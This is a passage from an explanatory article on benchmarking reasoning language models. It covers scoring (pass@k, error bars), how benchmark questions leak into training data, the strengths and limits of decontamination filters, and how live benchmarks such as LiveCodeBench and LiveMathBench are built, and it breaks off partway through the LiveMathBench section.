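# Evaluating reasoning models on contamination-resistant mathematics and coding benchmarks

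## The mathematics and coding tests and how they are scored

Developers of large language models track progress with benchmarks, which are sets of questions with known answers. A model's score is the share it gets right. Reasoning benchmarks usually consist of competition mathematics and short programming problems, because a program can easily check the answers. The best-known tests are static benchmarks, whose questions never change and are public on the web, where they can be collected as training data for new models. A high score on such a test can come from skill or from having seen the questions in training, and researchers cannot tell which from the score alone. Live benchmarks, the main response to this problem, keep adding dated new questions so that researchers can test a model on questions newer than its training data.

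A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, where it learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large corpus. Developers usually then train it to follow instructions and hold a conversation. A reasoning model is trained further to write out a long chain of working before it answers. Much of that training is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name that comes from *Tulu 3* (2024), a report on training an open model. Earlier methods used a second, learned model to judge each answer, whereas RLVR uses a checking program. The program compares the model's answer with the known answer and gives a reward of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a version in which the model writes a group of answers to the same question, and training makes the answers with higher rewards than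 the rest of the group more likely. *Low-probability Tokens Sustain Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Reward* (2025) credits large-scale RLVR with longer chains of working and better results on hard problems. Because the program checks only the final answer, a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

### MATH-500, AIME and HumanEval

*Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from American school competitions, each with a worked solution, and sets aside 5,000 of them for testing. The problems cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty. Models at the time scored between 3.0% and 6.9%. Six university students who each tried 20 of the problems got between 8 and 18 right. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated from the trend that a model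 would need around 10^35 parameters to reach 40%, which they called impractical. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 78.2% on part of the test. A model built on GPT-4 wrote many solutions to each problem, and a second model chose among them.

That part is what people now call MATH-500, and it is a by-product of data collection. Lightman and colleagues were paying people to label the individual steps of model-written solutions, and they worried about overfitting to the 7,500 training problems. So they moved 4,500 of the official test problems into their training set and kept the other 500, picked at random, for evaluation. (They also released the training set, which means that a public training dataset contains most of the original MATH test.)

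One MATH-500 question asks for how many whole numbers n greater than 1 the number 2^24 is a perfect nth power. The exponent n has to divide 24, which has seven divisors greater than 1, so the answer is 7. The model must put its final answer inside a LaTeX "boxed" command. A program extracts the answer and compares it with the stored one, allowing for equivalent forms such as 0.5 and 1/2. In *MathArena*, a live benchmark of recent contests, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) convert each answer into a symbolic expression and test it for equivalence. They also have a language model judge the answer, and they inspect the cases where the two methods disagree. They take this care because one misread answer on a 30-question test changes the score by more than three percentage points.

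The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a three-hour test with 15 questions, each of which has a whole number from 0 to 999 as its answer. The Mathematical Association of America invites the strongest scorers on two easier contests to take it. There are two versions each year, AIME I and an alternate, AIME II, and a student may take only one. AI researchers combine both, so the "AIME 2024" benchmark has 30 questions.

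The first question of the 2025 AIME I, reproduced in Art of Problem Solving's *2025 AIME I Problems/Problem 1*, asks for the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97. In base b these stand for b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 equals 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Only b = 21 and b = 49 qualify, and they sum to 70. Whole-number answers make checking easy and blind guessing close to useless. The change log of *AIME 2026* (2026), part of Inspect Evals, a public collection of AI tests, records a fix for cases where a model reaches its text limit before it finishes reasoning and returns nothing. The scorer now marks these cases wrong, so a reasoning model's score depends partly on the text limit the tester sets.

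The classic static test for code is HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek et al., 2021) introduced it alongside OpenAI's Codex model. Each problem gives the model the first line of a function and a description of what the function should do. One asks for the sum of all the odd elements in even positions of a list (counting from zero), so the list 5, 8, 7, 1 gives 12. A program then runs the model's code in a sealed-off environment on a set of unit tests, 7.7 per problem on average, and the code counts as correct if it passes them all. Chen and colleagues wrote the problems by hand to guard against contamination, because Codex had trained on a large part of GitHub, which held solutions to existing problems. More than ten public repositories there had solutions to problems from the contest site Codeforces alone.

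Code can pass the unit tests and still be wrong. When *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?* (2023) used a much larger set of tests for the same 164 problems, single-attempt pass rates fell by up to 19.3%. Similarly, a model can reach the correct final number in a mathematics problem through faulty working.

### One attempt and many

A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next. Pass@1 is the chance that a single attempt is right. Testers can estimate it from one attempt per question or, better, from the average of several. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k attempts is right. To estimate it, Chen and colleagues collect n attempts at a question, where n is at least k, count the c correct ones, and compute

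pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. The fraction is the share of all possible sets of k attempts that contain no correct answer. The test's score is the average over its questions.

If a model gets two of eight attempts at a question right, its measured accuracy on that question is 25%. There are C(8, 4) = 70 ways to choose four of the attempts, and C(6, 4) = 15 of them include only wrong ones, so pass@4 is 1 − 15/70, or 79%. Putting the measured accuracy directly into 1 − (1 − 0.25)^4 gives 68%, but Chen and colleagues show that this estimate is biased. It treats the 25% as exact, and because the formula is curved, errors in that figure lower the result on average instead of canceling out.

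Pass@1 and pass@k can differ greatly. The largest Codex model solved 28.8% of HumanEval problems with one attempt and 70.2% with a hundred. The second figure is useful to a programmer with a good set of tests, who can use them to filter out the failed attempts. Someone with a mathematics problem and no answer key has no such filter, so in that case pass@k is better read as a measure of what the model can sometimes do. Wu and colleagues treat a model's pass@16 before RLVR as a plausible ceiling on its existing ability. If training raises pass@1 but not above that ceiling, it may only have made the model more reliable on questions it could already sometimes solve. *Are Your LLMs Capable of Stable Reasoning?* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) instead measures consistency with G-Pass@k, the probability that at least a set share of k attempts is correct.

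Liu and colleagues also note that researchers usually save money by setting n equal to k. Pass@k is then the share of questions with at least one success, and it varies more from run to run. *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models* (2026) gives figures for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, with eight attempts at each AIME 2026 question. Over three repeats with different random seeds (the numbers that start the random choices), average accuracy stayed between 33.3% and 35.8%, while pass@8 was 53.3%, 56.7% and 66.7%.

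### How far chance can move a score

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, suggests thinking of a test's questions as a random draw from a much larger pool that the examiners could have used. What researchers want to know is the model's accuracy on the whole pool. If a model answers each of N questions once and gets a share p right, the standard error of that score is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / N )

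and a 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors either side. At 50% on 30 questions the standard error is 9.1 points and the interval is about 18 points either way, from 32% to 68%. On the 164 problems of HumanEval the margin is about 8 points, and on MATH-500 it is a little over 4.

The margin of error is wider when comparing scores from two separate tests, because both scores carry error. The standard error of the difference is the square root of the sum of the two squared standard errors. For two 30-question tests with scores near 50%, the margin grows to about 25 points. With one attempt per question, a model's drop from 60% on one year's AIME to 40% on the next could therefore be due to chance. By contrast, Inspect Evals lists two small OpenAI models on AIME 2026, GPT-5-nano at 76.7% and GPT-5.4-nano at 40.0%, with standard errors of 7.9 and 9.1 points. Their difference of 37 points is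 well outside the margin of about 24.

Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates the noise in these figures that comes from which questions are on the test from the noise that comes from which answers the model happens to produce. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured the second kind by running nine small reasoning models 20 times each, changing only the random seed. They report that pass@1 varied by 5 to 15 points. They call these figures standard deviations, but a score based on 30 independent right-or-wrong answers cannot have a standard deviation much above 9 points, so the larger figures are probably the spread between the lowest run and the highest. Running the same model on different hardware changed its AIME 2024 score by up to 8 points. They recommend averaging at least ten runs.

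Averaging repeated runs reduces only the noise in the model's answers. In one of Miller's examples, where the model's chance of success is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across the questions, two thirds of the variance comes from the answers and one third from the choice of questions. Under those assumptions, repeating a 30-question test cannot reduce the score's margin of error below about 10 points, or the margin for a comparison between two such tests below about 15.

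When two models take the same test, comparing them question by question cancels much of the noise, because the same questions tend to be hard for different models. Wang calculates that on HumanEval, the smallest difference distinguishable from chance is about 11 points when comparing overall scores, and 2 to 4 points with pairing and repeated attempts. Much of the evidence on contamination comes from comparing one model's scores on old and new questions, which can't be paired because the questions differ.

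The standard formula also fails at the extremes, giving a standard error of zero for a model that scores 30 out of 30. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) found in simulations that even with 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. They recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which runs from about 89% to 100% for a perfect score on 30 questions.

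### New questions and unfamiliar subjects

Contamination is the presence of test questions, answers or close variants in anything used to train or select a model. Even if a test's text never enters the training data, Balunovic and colleagues count it as contamination when developers use the test's scores to tune a model's settings or choose between versions of the model. The usual safeguard against training on test questions is to use questions published after the model's training cutoff, which is the date the developer gives for the newest material in the training data.

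A question is in-domain if it is of the same subject and kind as the questions in the training step under study, and out-of-domain otherwise. This is separate from whether the question is new, and a model may well have seen an out-of-domain question before. Suppose a developer trains a model with RLVR on mathematics. Two live benchmarks, LiveMathBench for mathematics and LiveCodeBench for programming, supply three of the four possible combinations of new or previously seen and in-domain or out-of-domain.

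| | In-domain: mathematics | Out-of-domain: programming |
|---|---|---|
| Model may have seen the questions | MATH-500 | Old LiveCodeBench problems |
| Questions are newer than the cutoff | A new LiveMathBench edition | LiveCodeBench problems from after the cutoff |

A gain on MATH-500 is the hardest to interpret, since the training may have improved the model's mathematics or only its recall of answers it had already seen. The model can't recall answers to the exact questions in a new LiveMathBench edition, but a gain there could still reflect only practice at contest mathematics. A gain on old LiveCodeBench problems may not show transfer, even though the training contained no programming, because the model may have read the solutions during pretraining and RLVR on mathematics could make it better at recalling them. Only a gain on the recent programming problems can't be explained by recalled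 solutions or practice at contest mathematics, though the model has still seen a great deal of other code in pretraining.

Both labels are relative to the model and its training. A question that is new to one model can already be familiar to its successor, and programming is out-of-domain for this training step but would be in-domain for RLVR on code. Researchers often use "out-of-distribution" for both. Lightman and colleagues used the term for a test drawn from recent exams in physics, chemistry, calculus and contest mathematics, all released after they had compiled the pretraining data. Every question was new, but the contest problems closely resembled the MATH problems in the training set, while chemistry was a different subject.

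## How published test questions get into training data

Most contamination comes from ordinary copying, with no intent to cheat. For example, the 2025 AIME I question about the bases in which 17 divides 97 appeared after the exam on a public page at Art of Problem Solving, a website for contest mathematics. AI researchers then copied the exam's questions into datasets for testing models. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) lists AIME 2024, AIME 2025, MATH-500 and AMC 2023 (an easier contest that leads to the AIME) among its sources, all on Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models and datasets. Such datasets pair each question with its answer in machine-readable form, which is as convenient for training as for testing.

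From there the question can reach a model at three stages of training. Pretraining text comes largely from automated web crawls, which pick up the question when they collect a solution page. Programming problems spread in a similar way through public code repositories, as Chen and colleagues noticed when they built HumanEval. Later, developers often train on problems with worked solutions, which teaches the model to reproduce whole derivations. The third stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs only the question and the final answer. The model never sees that answer but is rewarded for matching it, so a leaked AIME question trains the model to produce the same answer the test checks for.

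The best-documented case is NuminaMath, a collection of school and competition problems with worked solutions, whose 2024 version has about 860,000 problems. In *RLVR Datasets and Where to Find Them*, Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) traced 1.45 million problems from public RLVR sets to where someone first collected them. They made a short fingerprint of each problem's text and searched the datasets in order of release for its first occurrence. Where no fingerprint matched, they searched for problems with similar meaning and checked the matches by hand. More than 99.7% of the problems came from 20 sources. The problems included 107,244 from the Art of Problem Solving forum and 10,265 from the AMC and AIME.

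Many RLVR sets, including OpenR1-Math-220k and DAPO-Math-17K, overlap heavily with NuminaMath. *Prune as You Generate* (2026) describes the DAPO problems as coming from online mathematics resources and manual annotation, each rewritten to have a whole-number answer. Huang and colleagues traced only 5,294 problems to DAPO itself, so most of its roughly 17,000 had probably already been published elsewhere. Developers then merge these sets again. *Light-R1* (2025) started from about a million pooled questions, and *Stabilizing Knowledge, Promoting Reasoning* (2025) combines DAPO with DeepScaleR and Skywork-OR1. After a few rounds of merging, a developer may not know that a problem was ever on the AIME.

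Some training sets include problems from other benchmarks. DeepScaleR contains problems from Omni-MATH, a collection meant for testing, and one of them is also in MATH-500. In that problem, Archimedes picks x to make (2x − y)² − 2y² − 3y as small as possible, Brahmagupta then picks y to make it as large as possible, and the solver must find the best x, which is −3/8. The two copies differ only in formatting. If this problem is not removed before training on DeepScaleR, the model's MATH-500 score includes a question it was trained on.

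### Forms of contamination

A question without its answer does the least damage, since the model still has to solve it. An included answer lets the model recall the result, and a worked solution lets it recall the method too. The model can learn nearly as much from a reworded or translated copy as from the original. DeepMath-103K, another RLVR set, contains a reworded copy of a problem from the BeyondAIME test about 1,997 real numbers, with the same answer, 189548.

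A test question can also differ from a training problem but have the same solution. In a competition problem in the Big-Math training set, Sir Alex puts powers of two into nine cells under certain rules until one cell holds 2^n and the rest are empty. The solver has to give the maximum number of moves as a formula in n. The IMO-AnswerBench test has a version that sets n to 40 and adds an irrelevant genie to the story. A model that has memorized the formula only has to substitute 40 to get 200,293,447.

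Choosing between versions of a model by their test scores also contaminates the result, because the chosen version's score is then partly luck. Huang and colleagues used MATH-500 scores to choose their models, so they left that test out of their averages.

*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, August 2026) sorts contamination into five types, ordered so that each can survive the usual safeguard against the type before it.

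| Type | What reaches the model | Main safeguard |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The test question, in any wording or language | Keep the test private, or filter it out of training data |
| Derivative | The material the question was written from | Check where the questions come from |
| Temporal | An outcome that became known after the question was written | Ask about matters still unresolved at the training cutoff |
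| Distributional | Many questions built on the same pattern | Alter the questions or generate new ones |
| Acquired | The answer, found during the test itself | Isolate the model and review its activity |

Angulo and colleagues distinguish direct from derivative contamination by asking whether keeping the benchmark private would have prevented the exposure. This criterion works less well for contest mathematics, where the exam is usually public before anyone makes a benchmark from it. Making the AIME file on Hugging Face private would not remove the questions from the solution forums. The Sir Alex question fits the derivative type better, since it looks like an adaptation of the published problem. Temporal contamination is mainly a problem for forecasting questions and hardly arises in mathematics. The taxonomy has no separate type for choosing models by their test scores.

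Distributional contamination matters most for live benchmarks, because a question newer than the training cutoff can still follow the pattern of older problems. Some AIME 2025 questions, for example, resemble older ones.

### How overlap filters work and what they miss

Developers who want to keep test questions out of training data usually search for shared word sequences. A program first removes differences in capitals, spacing and mathematical markup. It then splits each test question into overlapping runs of, for example, 13 words (words 1 to 13, words 2 to 14, and so on). It searches every training item for these runs and discards items that contain too many.

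Suppose the question about bases reads, "Find the sum of all bases b above 9 in which the numeral 17 divides the numeral 97." Its 18 words contain six runs of 13 consecutive words. The filter removes a forum post that copies the question word for word, because the post matches all six runs. Another post might read, "In some bases larger than nine, 97 is a multiple of 17. What do those bases add up to?" The filter keeps this post because the two versions share no two consecutive words, although the answer is still 70.

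Xin (2026), in *What Should We Remove?*, measured how often this happens in RLVR data. The study compared 1.67 million items from 16 public sets, including NuminaMath-1.5, OpenR1-Math and DAPO-Math-17K, with 1,949 questions from MATH-500, AIME 2024 to 2026, AMC 2023 and GSM8K, a test of grade-school word problems. It tried increasingly flexible filters:

- Exact matching finds text that is identical, or nearly so, after the cleanup.
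- Word overlap adds items that contain at least half of a question's 13-word runs. It also adds items with a high Jaccard similarity, which is the number of text fragments two items share divided by the number found in either. A technique called MinHash estimates this quickly from 128 random fingerprints.
- Semantic matching uses a small model to turn each text into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and compares the lists by their cosine similarity, which is 1 when they point in the same direction.
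- In the last filter, a language model judges the doubtful pairs.

Two reviewers labeled 594 pairs of training and test questions without seeing the filters' scores. The table gives the results for the 146 pairs that Xin held back for the final check, weighted to represent all candidate pairs. It also gives the number of items each filter would remove from the full 1.67 million.

| Filter | Share of leaks found | Share of flagged pairs that were leaks | Items removed |
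|---|---|---|---|
| Exact matching | 7% | 100% | 82 |
| Plus word overlap | 30% | 70% | 1,021 |
| Plus semantic similarity of 0.95 or more | 63% | 82% | 1,491 |
| Plus semantic similarity of 0.80 or more | 99% | 16% | 16,067 |
| With a language model as judge | 98% | 98% | 1,314 |

The loosest filter fails because competition problems reuse a small number of templates. Reviewers checked 59 items it would remove and found that 52 were different problems, often with the same setup but new numbers. Word overlap can make the same mistake, and only 18% of its flags on the other 448 pairs were correct. The language-model judge did much better, but the shares in the second column include only leaks that at least one method found, so we don't know how many leaks every method missed.

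These results make some developers' assurances less convincing. *Stabilizing Knowledge* reports zero overlap with AIME 2024 and 2025 after filtering based on word sequences. This rules out close copies but provides little evidence about paraphrases.

A developer can also remove overlapping questions from the test instead of from the training data. *Concise-9B* (2026), a report on shortening a reasoning model's working, removes duplicates and any contest question that shares 13 consecutive words with the training data. This leaves 21 of the 30 questions from AIME 2024, 19 from AIME 2025 and 23 from AIME 2026. The filter may have removed some questions by mistake, but it removed seven from the 2026 exam, which was less than a year old. Scores on the smaller test are also noisier. At a score of 50%, the margin of error is about 22 percentage points on 19 questions, compared with 18 on 30. The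 filter checks only the developer's own training data, so the remaining questions could still be in the pretraining data of the model the developer started from.

### What searches of open training data find

When training data are public, researchers can search them for test questions. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, built a searchable index of 46 terabytes of text from two pretraining datasets and three web crawls from early 2025. They cut each test question into 50-character strings, starting a new string at every word, and calculated what share of the strings occurred in the text. They called a question clean if the share was below 20%, dirty if it was 80% or more, and suspicious if it was in between. Of the 24 benchmarks they checked, 12 had more than trivial contamination, and most of the contaminated questions appeared together with the correct answer. The highest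 figure, 40% for the reading test SQuAD, is less alarming than it sounds because they searched for the passages in reading tests, not the questions, and SQuAD's passages come from Wikipedia.

Exact search, like an overlap filter, misses reworded test questions. *SoftMatcha 2* (2026), a search tool that tolerates changed words, lists 36 examples that only its looser search flagged. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) looked on a much larger scale for soft contamination, meaning training items that have the same content as a test question but different wording. They searched a 1% sample of the pretraining text and all of the later instruction-training data for Olmo 3, a model whose developers publish its training data. For each test problem, they took the 100 most similar items from each of five datasets. A language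 model then judged whether learning to solve the training item would be enough to solve the test problem.

Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such duplicate for 76% of 468 Codeforces problems and for every problem in MBPP, a set of beginner's Python exercises. No standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the duplicate pairs. They consider their counts lower bounds, since they searched little of the pretraining text and the judge missed some real duplicates. But with 500 candidates per problem, even rare mistakes by the judge could produce a false match for many problems, so they had a stronger model recheck the flagged pairs.

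How much these duplicates matter depends on the test. One MBPP exercise asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its match in the training data is ordinary code that does this. Any large collection of Python is likely to include such code, and a model that learns from it has learned the skill the exercise is meant to measure. The Codeforces figure is more worrying because finding the right idea is a large part of solving a contest problem, and the judge also counted training items that supply the idea.

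Filtering also failed for Olmo's reinforcement-learning data, in which the search found exact copies of at least 49.5% of ZebraLogic, a set of logic puzzles on which the model's developers had reported a score. The developers have since fixed the error.

Counts of leaked items in RLVR training sets vary widely with the method. Huang and colleagues found 36,148 across 14 mathematics benchmarks, counting pairs with a semantic similarity of at least 90%. Xin's filter, which used a language model as a judge, flagged 1,314 across six. Part of the gap arises because Huang and colleagues checked more benchmarks, a few of which had been included whole in training sets. The larger count probably also includes false matches, since three of seven items that Xin sampled from those removed at a threshold of 0.90 were different problems from the benchmark questions they matched. The two studies used different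 embedding models, though, so their thresholds aren't strictly comparable. Huang and colleagues suspect that they undercounted, because they saw leaked multiple-choice questions that had been rewritten as open ones and had similarities of only about 80%.

### From exposure to higher scores

A search of the training data can show that a model had the chance to learn from a test question, but not how much this raised its score. The model may have retained nothing from one page among billions, or it may have been able to solve the question anyway. To measure the effect, researchers have to train models with and without the leaked questions and compare their scores.

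Huang and colleagues tested the effect of removing leaked test questions from RLVR training data. When they trained Qwen3-8B-Base on DAPO-Math-17K, removing the leaked questions changed its average over seven tests from 29.4% to 29.6%. With DeepScaleR, the average rose from 24.4% to 26.1%. They take this as a sign that leaked questions are poor training material. It isn't evidence that contamination is harmless, though, because Qwen3's pretraining data are secret and may already contain the questions, some of which earlier Qwen models can recite. If so, the experiment measured only the effect of a further exposure.

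Spiesberger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on half of MBPP. Training on exact copies raised its accuracy on that half from 46.4% to 63.0%, but only to 48.8% on the other half. Training on rephrased exercises with alternative solutions raised accuracy on the two halves by 8.7 and 7.2 points, and raised the score on HumanEval, a separate test, from 55.3% to 67.0%. The standard errors are 3 to 4 points per score, so the gains of 8.7 and 7.2 points could be due to chance. The gains from exact copies look like memorization, while the rise on HumanEval looks more like the result of practice at Python. Counting duplicates in the training data can't separate the two effects.

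Outsiders can't search the training data of most leading models because the developers keep it secret. The developers also disclose little about their own checks. Angulo and colleagues had two people examine the first capability score in each of 38 published documents. Only 5% of the documents fully described a safeguard against direct contamination of that score. None of the 12 system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside a model, mentioned one. Angulo and colleagues want everyone who publishes a score to state whether they controlled for each type of contamination. They accept "unknown" as an answer, which will often be the honest one for a closed model.

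Outsiders then have to rely on indirect evidence, such as whether a model can recite test questions or does worse on recent or rewritten ones. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026), a skeptical essay about AI, cites a review of 55 studies. The review found no detection method that works consistently across types of contamination and levels of access to the model.

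### Tests that models can take but not learn from

*LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant* (Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues, May 2026) argues that the root of the problem is publishing questions as plain text. It also describes drawbacks in the existing alternatives: private tests are hard for others to verify, constantly updated tests take a lot of work and make it difficult to compare models over time, and rewriting questions tends to make a test less useful. The paper proposes "contamination-resistant" datasets, which must meet a stricter standard than having new questions. A model should be able to answer a question in its published form but not learn from it.

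When a language model processes a question, it stores intermediate results for every word in a key-value cache so that it need not recompute them for each new word it generates. Under their proposal, benchmark makers would run the questions through a reference model and publish this cache, along with one more internal state from the end of the question, instead of the question text. The answers would stay readable. A model can generate a solution from the published cache and state, but standard training requires the original words.

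Al-Lawati and colleagues set three conditions. It must be impractical to reconstruct the question from the stored numbers, a model must answer about as well from them as from the text, and it must be possible to translate them for use in other models. Contest mathematics would be a severe test of the translation, since one altered digit can change the answer. Keeping the question secret may be even harder, because a model that can solve it from the stored numbers might also be able to repeat it, which would make the text public again.

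## How LiveCodeBench, LiveMathBench and MathArena are built

Live benchmarks publish their questions as ordinary text and rely on timing to protect against contamination, so they need a steady supply of new questions and a reliable date for each. LiveCodeBench, LiveMathBench and MathArena all take most of their questions from contests and exams written for people. They differ in how precisely they date questions, how often they add new ones and how soon after a contest they test models.

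### LiveCodeBench

*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects problems from LeetCode, AtCoder and Codeforces, three websites that hold regular programming contests. Thousands of people enter these contests, so mistakes in a problem are usually found quickly. A program saves the text of each new problem, the date of its contest, and any tests and correct solutions that the site makes available. It skips problems with images. It also skips problems that accept several different answers, because the benchmark grades code by comparing its output with a single stored answer.

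A copy of the dataset on Hugging Face includes a Codeforces problem about three cards marked a, b and c in a row. The model must write a program that decides whether the cards can be put in the order abc with at most one swap. The problem is dated August 21, 2023 and labeled "easy". One test uses all six possible orders. The correct output is NO for bca and cab, where every card is out of place, and YES for the other four.

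That test covers every possible row of cards, so a program that passes it must be correct. Most problems have far too many possible inputs to test them all, so the grading depends on how good the tests are. LiveCodeBench has about 17 tests per problem, compared with 7.7 in HumanEval. AtCoder publishes the hidden tests from its contests, and the benchmark uses them directly. LeetCode doesn't, so Jain and colleagues had GPT-4-Turbo write small programs that produce random inputs within each problem's limits. For some recent problems, they also added tests that LeetCode's grader had shown to people whose code failed.

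Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *LiveCodeBench Pro*, criticize LiveCodeBench because random test inputs can miss special cases, which lets wrong code get credit. The project's repository (LiveCodeBench, 2024) now uses a "lite" version by default, with many of the tests removed to save time. Its maintainers consider the scores similar to those from the full version and keep a public list of tests known to be faulty.

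The difficulty limits date from a time when models were much weaker. GPT-4 had a Codeforces rating of 392, which put it in the bottom 5% of contestants. Problems that every model fails can't show which model is better, so Jain and colleagues left out the hardest ones. The table gives the makeup of the May 2024 version. (AtCoder and Codeforces rate their problems on different scales.)

| Site | Contests | Highest rating allowed | Problems | Tests per problem |
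|---|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder | Beginner contests | 500 | 267 | 15.6 |
| LeetCode | All weekly and biweekly contests | None given | 235 | 19.0 |
| Codeforces | Divisions 3 and 4, the easiest | 1300 | 9 | 11.1 |

This version has only nine problems from Codeforces, so almost all of its problems come from two other sites. The mix affects what a score can show about contamination, because the drops in score after a model's cutoff appear mainly on LeetCode problems.

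LiveCodeBench has four tasks. In code generation, the model reads a problem and writes a program. In self-repair, it also sees the error message or failed test from its first attempt and tries to fix the code. In code execution, the model reads a finished program and an input, and predicts the output. In test output prediction, it predicts the output from the problem and an input, without seeing a program. For the card problem, the correct answer for the input bca would be NO. The first two tasks used all 511 problems in the May 2024 version. Code execution had 479 items made from human solutions to 85 LeetCode problems, and test output prediction had 442 items from 181 LeetCode problems.

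Models that did well on one task generally did well on the others. The correlation was above 0.88 for every pair of tasks and reached 0.98 for code generation and self-repair. But the gap between two models could differ a lot from task to task. When given a chance to repair their code, GPT-4-Turbo improved from 24.5% to 36.9% on the medium problems, while Google's Gemini Pro improved from 8.5% to 9.4%. The public leaderboard accepts new results only for code generation, and a "LiveCodeBench score" in a paper usually means that task.

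Jain and colleagues also compared models' scores on the easy LiveCodeBench problems with their scores on a version of HumanEval that has extra tests. The correlation was 0.72, and most of the models that did much better on HumanEval were fine-tuned open models. One small DeepSeek model solved 59.8% of HumanEval and 26.3% of the easy LiveCodeBench problems. Jain and colleagues suspect that these models overfit to HumanEval. Training on many short, self-contained functions could produce such a gap even if the models had never seen the test questions.

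### Choosing a time window

To score a model, a tester chooses a start date and an end date and calculates pass@1 on the problems released between them. The start date should come after the model's training cutoff. If the developer hasn't published a cutoff, Jain and colleagues use the model's release date, which is safer because it is later. For a fair comparison of two models, the window has to start after both cutoffs.

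Jain and colleagues based their main comparisons on problems from September 2023 onward because there were signs that DeepSeek's models had trained on older ones. This left 349 of the 511 problems. They estimated the resulting noise at 1 to 1.5 points by repeatedly drawing 349 problems from the full set. Those draws all come from the same 511 problems, so they are of little use for predicting how a model would do on other contests. The standard error for such predictions is as high as 2.7 points with 349 problems.

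The first release of LiveCodeBench had 400 problems, and later ones brought the total to 511 in May 2024, 612 in July, 713 in September and 880 in January 2025. Version 6 has 1,055 problems and runs to April 2025. According to an entry on systems-analysis.ru, it was still the latest official release on July 10, 2026, so the benchmark has no new problems for models whose training data run past April 2025.

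Each LiveCodeBench release contains all the earlier ones, which makes the version numbers easy to misread. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (2026) uses "V5" for problems from August 2024 to February 2025 and "V6" for those from February to May 2025. In the testing tool documented in EvalScope's *live code bench*, the latest release includes all 1,055 problems unless the user sets dates. A "LiveCodeBench v6" score can thus refer to the whole collection or only to its last few months, and readers need the dates to tell which. The whole collection includes problems from 2023, which any recent model may have been trained on. Version 6 added only 175 problems to version 5, and at a score of 50% the margin of error is about 7 points on those, compared with 3 on the full set.

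### LiveCodeBench Pro

LiveCodeBench Pro is a separate benchmark from a different team, Zheng and colleagues, and its problems are much harder. The June 2025 version has 584 problems from Codeforces, the International Olympiad in Informatics and the ICPC, a contest for university teams. The team left out LeetCode because they consider its problems easier and especially prone to contamination. To avoid generated tests, they take only problems whose complete tests become available after the contest. The organizers have already checked these tests against known faulty and slow solutions.

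LiveCodeBench Pro includes much harder problems than LiveCodeBench, as their Codeforces ratings show. A problem's rating is that of a contestant who would have a 50% chance of solving it. In LiveCodeBench, problems rated above 1000 count as hard, and none are rated above 1300. In LiveCodeBench Pro, problems rated up to 2000 count as easy, those between 2000 and 3000 as medium, and those above 3000 as hard. More than 99.9% of contestants fail to solve the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro.

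The best model in the June 2025 paper, OpenAI's o4-mini-high, solved 83.1% of the easy problems, 53.5% of the medium ones and none of the hard ones. Every percentage Zheng and colleagues report is a multiple of 1/71, so they apparently tested the models on 71 problems per tier rather than on all 584. That would make the margin of error on the medium score about 12 points.

Medalists from international contests labeled each problem with the skills it requires and what makes it difficult. "Knowledge-heavy" problems are much easier for someone who knows the right technique. In one, the solver must find the fewest digits to change in a long string of 0s and 1s so that a given shorter string appears in it. The strings can have up to a million digits, so comparing them at every position would take too long, but a standard method, the fast Fourier transform, counts the mismatches at all positions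 together. "Logic-heavy" problems need a long and careful derivation. "Observation-heavy" problems depend on a single insight, after which the program may be only a few lines long.

Models did worst on observation-heavy problems, where most models had ratings below 1500, while human contestants performed more evenly across problem types. Zheng and colleagues compared 125 failed programs by o3-mini, another OpenAI model, with 125 by people with similar ratings, and found that the model's mistakes were more often in the idea than in the code. They point out that standard techniques appear word for word in training data, so even a high score on new problems may depend heavily on training on old ones.

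Zheng and colleagues save each problem during the contest, before anyone posts a solution. If they also test the model then, even one with web access would find no solutions. Saving problems early doesn't protect a test done a year later, when a newer model may have trained on solutions people have posted since. They note that even o4-mini came out after they had assembled the problems, although its training data may well have ended earlier.

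### LiveMathBench

The December 2024 edition of LiveMathBench, by Liu and colleagues, has 119 questions: 46 from the AMC, 44 from mock versions of China's college entrance exam, 18 from China's national olympiad, and 11 from the William Lowell Putnam competition, a very hard contest for undergraduates. Each question appears in both English and Chinese. Liu and colleagues usually removed the options from multiple-choice questions, so a model can't score 20% by guessing among five answers.

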